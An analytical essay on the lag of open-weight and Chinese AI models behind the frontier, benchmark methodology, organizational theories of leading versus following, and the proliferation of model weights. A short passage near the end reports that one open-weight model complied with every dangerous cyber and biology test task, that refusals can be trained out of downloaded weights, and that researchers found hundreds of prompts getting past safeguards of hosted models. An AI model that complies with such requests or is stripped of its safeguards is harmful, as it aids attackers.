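Here $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%, and $a$ measures how sharply scores rise around that point. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best predict models' actual scores. A model therefore doesn't have to take every test, and nobody has to weight the tests by hand. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

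### Three months, then four

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models were 3.5 months behind on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average capability gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average for that year so far at four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. Its list of research on the subject, *Open-weight models*, runs to late October 2026 and has no newer general figure.

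Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening of the gap, but the evidence for that is weak because four months is well within the earlier interval and the method had changed. The first average covered capability levels reached since January 2023, while the second covered the days from January to May 2026.

The two May figures, a gap of four months and a gap of 8 points, are also inconsistent with each other. By the formula above, at 14 points a year, four months is 4.7 points and 8 points is nearly seven months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

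The mismatch comes mostly from how the method treats near-ties. In the May data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi was more than eight months behind if measured from GPT-5 and five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Both figures are defensible because frontier scores rise in jumps, and neither model matched Kimi's score exactly.

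The method behind the published average favors the follower more than either comparison does. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

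Kimi K2.6 probably beat Gemini 3 Pro that often, since the plausible ranges of their scores overlap a great deal. If so, it would count as level with the frontier as it stood until GPT-5.2 appeared on 11 December, and its lag would be a little over four months. If it also counted as level with GPT-5.2, the lag would fall to two and a half months.

When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six. At 14 points a year, six months is 7 points, close to the measured gap of 8. The looser rule also makes models with few test results look closer to the frontier, because their scores are less certain and so more likely to beat an old leader's in one resample out of 20.

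A lag also grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight model. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro when it came out, and more than six months behind by the end of May. Lags measured on a model's release day therefore make followers look closer than averages over time do. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a release-day lag. By 3 December, the date of Raschka's comparison, the model was 93 days behind.

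### Lag and gap since DeepSeek's R1

Epoch AI has also published a full table of scores as of 1 September 2026, which allows a later estimate. The table below covers most of the open-weight releases that set a new open-weight record from January 2025 on. The lag is the time between the day a frontier model first passed the open-weight model's score and the open-weight model's release. The gap is the difference in score between the open-weight model and the best model available on its release day. Both use central estimates and make no allowance for ties.

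| Open-weight model | Announced | ECI | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 months | 3.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 months | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3 months | 2.7 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 months | 4.2 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 months | 6.9 points |
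| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | 6.9 months | 10.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

R1 was unusually close to the frontier. Since November 2025 the lag has stayed between four and seven months, with no clear trend. The capability gap more than doubled between November and June, then halved in a single month when Kimi K3 came out. In mid-June followers could have seemed further behind than at any time since R1, only a month before what looked like a dramatic recovery. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so only the large movements mean much.

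The July recovery happened partly because the frontier paused. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 in June and still held it at the end of August, when the long-run trend would have put the frontier at 165. By then, Kimi K3's lag had grown to almost six months, and it would have been nearly 8 points behind if the frontier had kept to that trend.

### Public and private tests

Followers are further behind on tests whose questions they can't see. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed proprietary models by roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. The lag is the number of months between the first proprietary model and the first open-weight model to reach the same score, measured at a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and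 had grown since.

The most likely reason is that developers train towards the tests they know. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can easily raise its score on a public benchmark by training on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's. Leaders can do this too, but Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. If so, an index built largely on public tests understates the lag. It probably understates the lag in ordinary work even more, because private benchmarks also favor the neat, checkable problems that every developer trains on. Leaders also have more business customers, so they learn more about where their models fail in practice.

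Private tests may overstate how far behind followers are, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid the Chinese developers' own servers and run open-weight models through other hosting companies, whose software sometimes has faults that slightly lower a model's scores. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, which counts as a private test, and that may have helped its models reach some scores early.

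A new test is a useful check because nobody has had much time to train for it. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported results from a benchmark in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. These lags are closer to the strict six-month average than to the published four months, and shorter than the eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

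### Models that leaders have not released

All these figures compare public releases, so they understate the leaders' position whenever a leader has a better model it hasn't released. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. Its employees had been using a version since 24 February, according to scaling01, who estimates the model's ECI at 161. The best publicly available model in early April scored 158.6.

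Leaders also hold models back for testing before release. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out, and they estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5. If OpenAI had also held back GPT-5.4 Pro for 114 days, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 as soon as training ended, Kimi K3 would have been about eight months behind in development instead of four. The followers' own delays would shorten that lag, but scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese ones, which could add a month to the true lag.

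The lags so far are measured backward, from a follower's model to the date when the frontier passed it. A lag can also be measured forward, as the time followers will need to match the leader's current model. In July, scaling01 calculated that if Chinese models kept to their trend, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Using Moonshot's own, steeper trend, the date was 23 December 2026. Either date implies a lag well above the four to five months that the same analysis found when measuring backward from Kimi K3. Such forecasts are less certain than backward measurements, but a government needs them to know how long a new capability will stay in few hands.

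### Open-weight developers and Chinese developers

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to December 2025. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was 14, the time China took to match GPT-4. Press reports often use the Chinese lag interchangeably with the lag of open-weight models, which Epoch AI had found to be 3.5 months over nearly the same period.

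Chinese and open-weight models overlap heavily, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the two groups were less alike in 2024. In July 2024 the American company Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI rated level with the best proprietary model then available. This eliminated the open-weight lag for a few weeks, but not the Chinese lag. The calculations also differ, because the one for China treats two models as equal if they are within a point of each other, while the one for open-weight models allowed any difference that was not statistically significant.

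Alibaba did not release the parameters of Qwen3-Max, so some strong Chinese models are missing from the open-weight figures. American companies deliberately publish open-weight models that are weaker than their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. The open-weight model scored 9 points lower, even though OpenAI was already able to build a stronger one.

The distinction between the open-weight lag and China's lag matters less than it did, because Chinese developers have made almost every leading open-weight model since R1. It could matter more again if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models, because the open-weight lag would then grow while China's stayed the same.

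### Is China closing the gap?

In the summer of 2026 many people concluded that the American lead in AI was shrinking. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A few days later, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

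The most quoted figures come from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. It put the performance gap between Chinese and US AI at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March and described it as effectively closed.

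The percentage difference between two models' scores is a poor measure of how far behind one of them is. Kimi K3's ECI in July was only 3.2% below Fable 5's, but that is a gap of 5 points, or more than four months of progress at the frontier. GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 22% below Fable 5 on the same scale, though it is far less capable. In March 2026, when Stanford found a gap of 2.7%, the best open-weight model was 10 points behind on the ECI, or about seven months. The fall in Bloomberg Intelligence's figure over 2026 is still evidence that Chinese models improved faster on whatever it measures, but it doesn't show how far behind they were.

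The choice of index can change the estimated lag by a factor of three or more. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 lagged by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The shorter estimate would justify describing the lag in weeks, but the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to work as an agent and fairly short programming problems, the skills Chinese companies have pursued hardest. scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a bad one to general capability. If the trends at the time continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on that index in late 2027, but never on the ECI. Neither projection deserves much confidence, because both assume that several years of steady progress will continue unchanged.

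Cloutier and colleagues make a better case that catching up is getting faster. They divide recent history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose benchmarks that mattered in each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the proprietary model that opened the era. This took 8.5 months for OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5, which they regard as the start of the agent era. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

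Three eras give only two steps from which to judge a trend, and the second depends on which model is taken as the start of the third era. If it is GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the chosen agent benchmarks, open-weight models took six months to catch up, and the lag fell by about 30% instead of half. A follower that matches the first model of an era can also still be behind the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, American companies had released several better models. Cloutier and colleagues' composite score puts Kimi K3 above Fable 5, but they say they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

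The choice of starting point may also explain some of the apparent narrowing of the gap. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Epoch AI's calculation never shows a lag of more than 14 months, but its data begin in 2023 and could have missed a longer lag before then. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese government research academy, was less optimistic than Zhang in the same China Daily article, saying that Chinese models are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

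The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, putting the model about eight months behind the frontier. The model's ECI score implies nearly the same lag, since GPT-5 had passed that score eight and a half months earlier. CAISI's figure is right for DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, but the best Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, was only about five months behind, and it came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro.

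Forecasts for Chinese models worsened in late November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that they may fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls, the state of China's own chips and software, and a crackdown on training with American models' output. This is a prediction, and no index has yet recorded a lag that long for the best Chinese model of 2026. The causes are real, but most of them also existed in the spring and summer, when Chinese developers kept up.

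The two kinds of autumn report can both be correct, because when the frontier moves fast, a follower can be closer to it in time than before but further behind in capability. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it was released in November, a shorter lag than Kimi K3's in July, though measured on a different index. By 3 December it was 31 points behind the best proprietary model. Proprietary models had only reached its score at the beginning of September, so if both figures are right, the frontier rose by up to 31 points in about three months.

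## Whether leading needs a different organization from following

Most followers have far less compute than the leaders, which explains much of their lag. But a company that is good at following may also be organized in a way that makes it bad at leading, in which case more compute alone would not put it ahead.

Some people think leading and following are different kinds of work. They say a leader has to choose among unproven directions and keep funding the search while most of them fail, whereas a follower has to carry out a known plan quickly and cheaply. Others think the difference is only one of degree, because followers do the same sort of research as leaders but with better information about where to look.

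### How to read a failure

A small calculation brings out what is right about the first view. Suppose there are $n$ possible approaches to a goal, all equally promising, and at most one of them works. A developer starts with a probability $p$ that one of them does. After $k$ failures, the probability that one of the remaining approaches works is

$$P = \frac{p\,(n-k)}{n - p\,k}$$

Suppose a leader and a follower have each tried eight of ten approaches, and all eight failed. If the leader began with even odds that any approach would work ($p = 0.5$), there is now a one-in-six chance that one of the remaining two works, and a one-in-twelve chance that its next attempt succeeds. The follower knows that the goal is reachable ($p = 1$), so its next attempt has a one-in-two chance, and the failures that give the leader a reason to give up give the follower a reason to continue.

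An organization that punishes failure can therefore still be a decent follower. The French ministers who dismissed their scientists got a hydrogen bomb on time, but similar dismissals might well have ended the American program in 1950, when nobody knew whether such a bomb was possible.

But leaders don't always have a low chance of success. A company that trains a larger model by a proven recipe has a $p$ close to one, even if nobody has reached the resulting score before. And a follower that knows only that something is possible may still have to try nearly all the approaches, as the Chinese and French bomb designers did. The amount of searching a developer has to do depends more on what it knows than on whether it is first.

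### What imitation costs in other industries

If following took only execution, imitators should save most of what innovators spend on research. In 1981, Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner tried to measure the saving, using figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, legally imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. No imitator had appeared for 14 of the products, so the figures for those 14 are the innovators' own estimates.

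Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, the cost ratio was either below 40% or above 90%. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its rivals could not easily get. Patents gave limited protection. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically added only 11% to the cost of imitation.

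These ratios probably understate how much research an imitator avoids. The costs include building factories and starting marketing, which an imitator has to pay for too. The sample also includes only products that reached the market, so it leaves out projects that innovators abandoned, and paying for those is supposed to be what makes leading different. Even so, the typical imitator had to run a substantial development project of its own.

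### Why followers need researchers

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explain why imitators can't simply skip research. Absorptive capacity is their name for a company's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, understand it and apply it, and they argue that a company gets this ability largely by doing research itself. Their model can be written as

$$z = M + \gamma\,(\theta S + T)$$

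Here $z$ is the company's new technical knowledge, $M$ is its own research, $S$ is its competitors' research, $\theta$ is the share of that research that leaks out, and $T$ is knowledge from outside the industry, such as universities. Absorptive capacity, $\gamma$, runs from 0 to 1 and rises with $M$. A company that does no research in a difficult field has $\gamma$ near zero and learns almost nothing, however much its competitors publish. In an easy field, $\gamma$ is high for every company.

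The model predicts that companies will do more research where outside knowledge is harder to use. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, using their spending from 1975 to 1977. Findings from basic science are usually harder to apply than those from applied science. The more an industry relied on basic science, the more its companies spent on research, while greater reliance on applied science had no such effect. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies spent more where more of their results leaked to rivals, although economists usually expect leaks to discourage research.

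This is indirect evidence, because the data show what companies spent, not what they learned. The model does fit DeepSeek's R1 well, because DeepSeek already had GRPO and people who knew how to use it when OpenAI's announcement of o1 provided a vague hint.

Cohen and Levinthal lean towards the view that leading and following differ in degree. Drawing on psychology, they conclude that the capacities to absorb and to create knowledge are "quite similar", since both depend on what people already know. But they see one tension inside organizations. Colleagues who all share the same specialized knowledge communicate easily but are more likely to overlook outside ideas, and practice at familiar work makes a group more efficient without giving it the variety it needs to do something new. A group that has spent years perfecting one method might therefore be better at following than leading.

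They also warn of "lockout," in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice when the field becomes important, and by then would have to pay more to get back in. Hiring can't easily solve this, because new staff need time to learn how the company works.

### When the rules for catching up stop working

The best-known theory of why good followers fail to become leaders is about countries. *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) models an economy in which managers both adopt technology from the frontier and invent their own. Choosing highly skilled managers matters more for invention than for adoption. A country far behind the frontier can therefore do well with large established firms, long-term relationships and heavy investment, even if it keeps mediocre managers in their jobs. Closer to the frontier, it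 does better with younger firms and stricter selection of managers.

A simplified version makes the mechanism clear. Let $a$ be a country's productivity as a fraction of the frontier's. Its growth rate is

$$g = \frac{\eta}{a} + s$$

The first term is growth from adoption, which is fast when there is a lot left to adopt, and $s$ is growth from invention. Suppose $\eta$ is 1%, and $s$ is 1% with poorly selected managers and 3% with well selected ones. At a fifth of the frontier's productivity, the country grows 6% a year with poor selection and 8% with good selection, so selection matters only moderately. At the frontier, it grows 2% with poor selection and 4% with good selection.

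If the frontier grows 4% a year, the country with poor selection catches up to a third of the frontier's productivity and then stays there. Until then, its policies would look successful. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the firms that benefit from those policies can bribe politicians to keep them. In their model, a country far from the frontier can also make the opposite mistake and drop its investment-based policies too soon.

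In the *Distance to Frontier* model, every country both leads and follows, and only the proportions change as it approaches the frontier. The difference is one of degree, but institutions that suit one activity suit the other badly, and a country may be unable to change them. The two views of leading and following are therefore closer than they first seem. *Distance to Frontier* is a theoretical paper with less evidence behind it than its fame suggests, but *Creative Destruction, Distance to Frontier, and Economic Development* fits a related model to data on Indian and American firms and reaches a similar conclusion, that favoring the more productive firms can help a poor country and harm one near the frontier.

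Whether any of this carries over from countries to AI laboratories is uncertain. A country takes decades to approach the frontier, so its firms and politicians have time to settle into habits. DeepSeek was only about two years old when it came within weeks of the frontier.

### Copying weapons

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying a rival's military technology has become much harder as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite extensive espionage and foreign trade.

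In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), the Gillis explain that stolen designs omit many details, and that a modern aircraft has hundreds of thousands of components, any of which can fail because of a tiny production error. The knowledge needed to avoid these errors is mostly tacit and spread across thousands of people. China had worked on one type of jet engine since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. When political scientists objected that a determined state will find a way, Mauro Gilli answered that some skills take a long time to learn however much a government wants them.

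If this is right, following in an advanced technology takes nearly as capable an organization as leading. Training a frontier AI model depends on tacit knowledge, as building a jet engine does, but a finished model is a file, and an exact copy works as well as the original. The core teams behind GPT-3 and Meta's replica of it were also small, so a few people who changed employers could take much of the knowledge with them. Frontier laboratories now employ far more people, which may make AI more like jet engines.

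The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in a 2010 book, reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require major reorganization, and few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganization. Horowitz expects expensive innovations to strengthen the existing powers, and those that require major reorganization to give the first adopter a longer advantage.

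Horowitz rates the organizational barrier to nuclear weapons as low, but he is measuring how much an armed force must change to use them. His rating is therefore compatible with the view of Hymans, who studies how states build the weapons and blames bad management for most failed bomb programs. The same distinction between building and using may apply to AI. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects first movers to have limited advantages in most uses of AI, but thinks armed forces may have to reorganize to use it well.

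His measure of organizational capacity has three parts: how broadly an organization defines its task, how much it spends on experiments, and how old it is, since he expects older organizations to be more rigid. YRIS's *Book Review* objects that the concept is vague enough to become circular. If we infer a state's capacity from its success, we can't then use that capacity to explain the success. Any claim that AI companies succeed because of their culture could be circular in the same way.

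### DeepSeek and Moonshot

By most accounts, DeepSeek does not fit the idea that followers mainly execute. That idea implies a disciplined engineering company with a clear chain of command, and DeepSeek is close to the opposite. *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (姜, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the company had never had more than 200 employees, and that more than half of them worked on algorithms. Over a hundred people shared a single technical document so that they could all see what the others were doing.

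*DeepSeek无人创业* (冯, 2026) describes a research team with roughly two levels, the founder Liang Wenfeng and everyone else. Most researchers are young graduates of top universities. They have no formal performance targets and don't work overtime, because Liang believes that people can do only six to eight hours of good work a day and that tired people waste computing power on bad decisions. When a junior researcher has a good idea, the company moves resources to it.

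These accounts come from people who are close to the company or admire it, so they may be flattering. But they fit its published work, which includes original methods as well as copies of other companies' results, as Moonshot's does. So these two followers also choose among unproven directions. If Epoch AI is right that a shortage of compute encourages risky ideas, they may choose more boldly than the leaders.

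Neither has taken the overall lead, however. DeepSeek has the free, flat organization that people recommend for leading, but so far it has been a very good follower. The obvious explanation is compute, and DeepSeek seems to be preparing to use more of it. In June 2026 it announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department (Hale, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, 2026). Many of the jobs involved running large computing clusters. In September it advertised 150 more engineering posts, this time mostly for people with two to ten years of experience (Yicai Global, *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*). In late October, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) described it as still expanding quickly.

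As DeepSeek grows, a shared document that works for a hundred people may be useless for a thousand, and experienced engineers may expect managers and targets. If the company gets closer to the frontier as it becomes larger and more conventional, its small size and informality were probably less important than its admirers think.

Liang told investors in the first half of 2026 that failing to keep the team stable was DeepSeek's biggest risk. Several well-known researchers had left in the preceding months, including Luo Fuli, who went to run the AI laboratory at the electronics company Xiaomi, and Guo Daya, who went to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. 冯 adds that the overall rate of departures was not especially high, and that few people have left since DeepSeek raised outside money and gave employees stock options.

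### xAI and Meta

Two American companies with far more money tried to catch up. The table compares each model with the best rival available on the day it came out. It uses Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, which differ slightly from its September scores.

| Developer | Model and date | ECI | Best rival then | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | o3, 147.3 | 0.1 ahead |
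| DeepSeek | V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 7.0 behind |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 2.6 behind |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 behind |

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main rivals had started. Its job advertisements described a flat organization in which everyone does hands-on work, much like DeepSeek's. Its strength was building quickly at large scale, and in 2024 it assembled a data center with 100,000 chips in about four months. It caught up with the frontier with Grok 4, though a lead of 0.1 points is too small to be meaningful.

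Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 with about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a hundredth as many. xAI reached the frontier mostly by doing more of what others had already proved would work, and OpenAI passed it a month later. By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left. In November, Gul described the frontier contest as one among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, 2026).

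xAI's example weakens the idea that reaching the top of an index requires a special gift for choosing directions. A company with enough compute can get there, at least briefly, by executing a known plan. Reasoning models were a different matter, because somebody had to bet on them before there was a plan to execute.

A rich and experienced company can also fall behind, as Meta did. Its Llama 3.1 model briefly matched the frontier, but Llama 4 disappointed users in the spring of 2025. That June, Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI division. It then recruited researchers from its rivals with enormous pay offers, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from its older AI groups.

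Meta released Muse Spark ten months after the Scale AI deal. It scored one point less than GPT-5.4, well within the margin of error, and a frontier model had first beaten its score about two months earlier. Meta recovered faster than Cohen and Levinthal's warning about hired talent would suggest. But it was rebuilding an existing organization, so new researchers could work with its engineers and use its chips and data from their first day.

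It's hard to say why Muse Spark improved on Llama 4, because Meta changed its leaders, researchers and reporting lines at about the same time, and its spending on compute was also rising. The rebuilt team was close behind the frontier in April but has not led since.

### Late entrants and failed followers

Gul gives two examples of companies that started late in AI but whose models were soon widely used, which would be very unlikely if lockout were severe. Xiaomi released its first models only in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter.

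Popularity on a marketplace partly reflects low prices, so these figures do not show that either company is at the frontier, but they do suggest that newcomers can become competent quickly. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, DeepSeek and others have made learning easier by publishing their methods and models, so a newcomer needs less research of its own to use them. Xiaomi also gained some of the experience it lacked by hiring Luo from DeepSeek.

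All these companies are well known because they succeeded, at least for a time. Many others tried to build competitive models and gave up, and few people write about how they were managed. An exception is the American company Inflection AI, which on paper had much the same strengths as DeepSeek. It had a small team of well-known researchers and raised $1.3 billion in 2023, but nine months later most of its staff left for Microsoft.

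If flat organizations are common among failed followers too, then flatness doesn't explain DeepSeek's success. To find out, we would need a list of every company that started, with its budget and structure. Hymans could do something like this for nuclear weapons because so few states had tried to build them. Nobody has made such a list for AI developers.

### Could a state program lead?

People who think that leading and following differ in kind sometimes conclude that a hierarchical state program could catch up in AI but never take the lead. They argue that ministers can order a project to match a known result but not to come up with an idea nobody has had. Ministers also tend to reward officials for meeting targets, which works better when someone else has already shown what the target should be.

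China's recent success in AI is weak evidence either way, because China has no such program at the frontier. Gul describes dozens of competing Chinese companies with very different origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. The government supports the industry, but it didn't choose the companies' research directions.

The models that governments have paid for more directly have been modest. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research center funded by Abu Dhabi's government, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. It performed somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was already six months old. The institute's later models were much smaller. Two years later, Switzerland's federal universities and its national supercomputing center released Apertus. They wanted it to be transparent and to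 work in many languages, and did not try to match the frontier.

Neither case is a fair test, because Falcon's makers had much less compute than the leaders and the Swiss had a different goal. A private company with the same resources would probably have done no better.

Military research offers better evidence, but it is mixed. Andrea and Mauro Gilli note that the Soviet Union achieved a great deal by imitation in the first half of the twentieth century, but could no longer keep up with American technology by the 1970s. That fits the claim well, although the Soviet economy was also much smaller than the American one. Cheung (2010), in *The Chinese Defense Economy's Long March from Imitation to Innovation*, expected China's state-run defense sector to join the top tier eventually, because it had money, political support and access to foreign technology. The exploding jet engines of 2019 suggest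 that the last part of catching up is slow, but not that it is impossible.

The Manhattan Project is the clearest counterexample. The United States government ran it under military command, with secrecy and a strict chain of authority, and it built the first fission bomb. It did so by giving scientists at Los Alamos a lot of freedom to argue about the physics, and by paying for several ways of producing bomb material before anyone knew which would work. In the earlier calculation, funding several methods amounts to testing several of the $n$ approaches at the same time, which a government can afford more easily than most companies.

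So hierarchy at the top does not rule out leading. Leading probably depends more on whether someone with authority can recognize a good idea from a junior person and move resources to it. The Chinese hydrogen bomb program did this quickly and the French one slowly, though both were state programs. DeepSeek has a flat structure but highly centralized control, since one man can decide where the compute goes.

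A narrower claim could still be true, that a state program would be too slow to change direction in a field that moves as fast as AI. The clearest evidence against it would be a state laboratory that was the first to demonstrate a new kind of capability, as OpenAI was with reasoning models, rather than the first to train a larger version of a familiar system. It would also count against the claim if private followers with equal compute failed to lead as often as state laboratories did, because hierarchy could not then explain the failure. Evidence for the claim would be a state laboratory that had as much compute as the leaders and matched each advance within months, but never made one first. No government has yet given its own laboratory that much compute.

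## Proliferation: building a model, or obtaining one

A government without a frontier laboratory can still obtain a model close to the frontier, because other developers publish theirs. Nuclear weapons have never spread this way, since every new nuclear state had to make or acquire its own bomb material and devices. Britain received blueprints of an American hydrogen bomb in 1958, but it still had to build each weapon. If the Soviet Union had given China the prototype fission bomb it promised, China would have needed its own factories to make a second one. A trained AI model is a file, so once a follower publishes one, anyone with suitable computers can copy it instead of developing their own.

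The number of states that can build a bomb is therefore a good measure of nuclear proliferation, but the number of developers that can train a frontier model leaves out nearly everyone who can use one.

### Training, running and using a model

It helps to count three groups separately: actors that can train a model at a given level, those that can run a published model on computers they control, and those that can use one through a company's service. Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities gives rough requirements for each group for models like GPT-3.

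| Activity | Compute cost | Skill needed | Who could do it in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train such a model | About $10 million | Four people with two years' combined experience | AI companies with over $10 million, some with academic or state partners |
| Run BLOOM, a published model | $240 a day | One outstanding computer science graduate, after three months' work | Hundreds to thousands of people |
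| Use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service | $4,000 for as much text as BLOOM writes in a day | Almost none | Anyone OpenAI accepted as a customer |

Publishing a method helps a rival much less than publishing a model. Cottier estimates that disclosing every setting used to train a model like GPT-3 saves someone replicating it about 8% of the compute, whereas publishing the parameters saves all of it.

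A hosted model reaches the most people, but the company that runs it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses those powers over anyone who downloads the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test. Training GLM-5.2 to refuse would have helped only against casual misuse, since anyone who runs the model can train the refusals away.

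AI services have weaknesses too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that got around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and xAI can fix their models once they learn of such prompts, but nobody can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied.

### What it costs to run a published model

Cottier also estimated that using a GPT-3-like model on the largest scale that seemed practical would cost about $2.6 million in compute, or 20% of the cost of developing the model, with a 90% confidence interval of 10% to 68%. The estimate draws on two hypothetical projects. Writing as much text as 1% of all posts on Twitter for a year would take about $160,000 in compute and ten staff, and helping a million programmers work slightly faster would take about $2 million and 20 staff.

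If running a model costs 20% as much as developing it, a group planning such large-scale use could cut its compute bill by five-sixths by downloading the model instead. A small user would save almost all of the cost, since running BLOOM for a day cost about 1/25,000 as much as Meta's whole project to replicate GPT-3.

Cottier concluded that anyone hoping to limit the spread of such models should focus on development, where the barriers are highest. He recognized that this advice depends on developers keeping their models private. Chip export restrictions, for instance, can make a model harder to train, but they do little to stop someone from downloading one.

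The 20% figure is now mostly of historical interest, because reasoning models have moved some of the cost from training to use.

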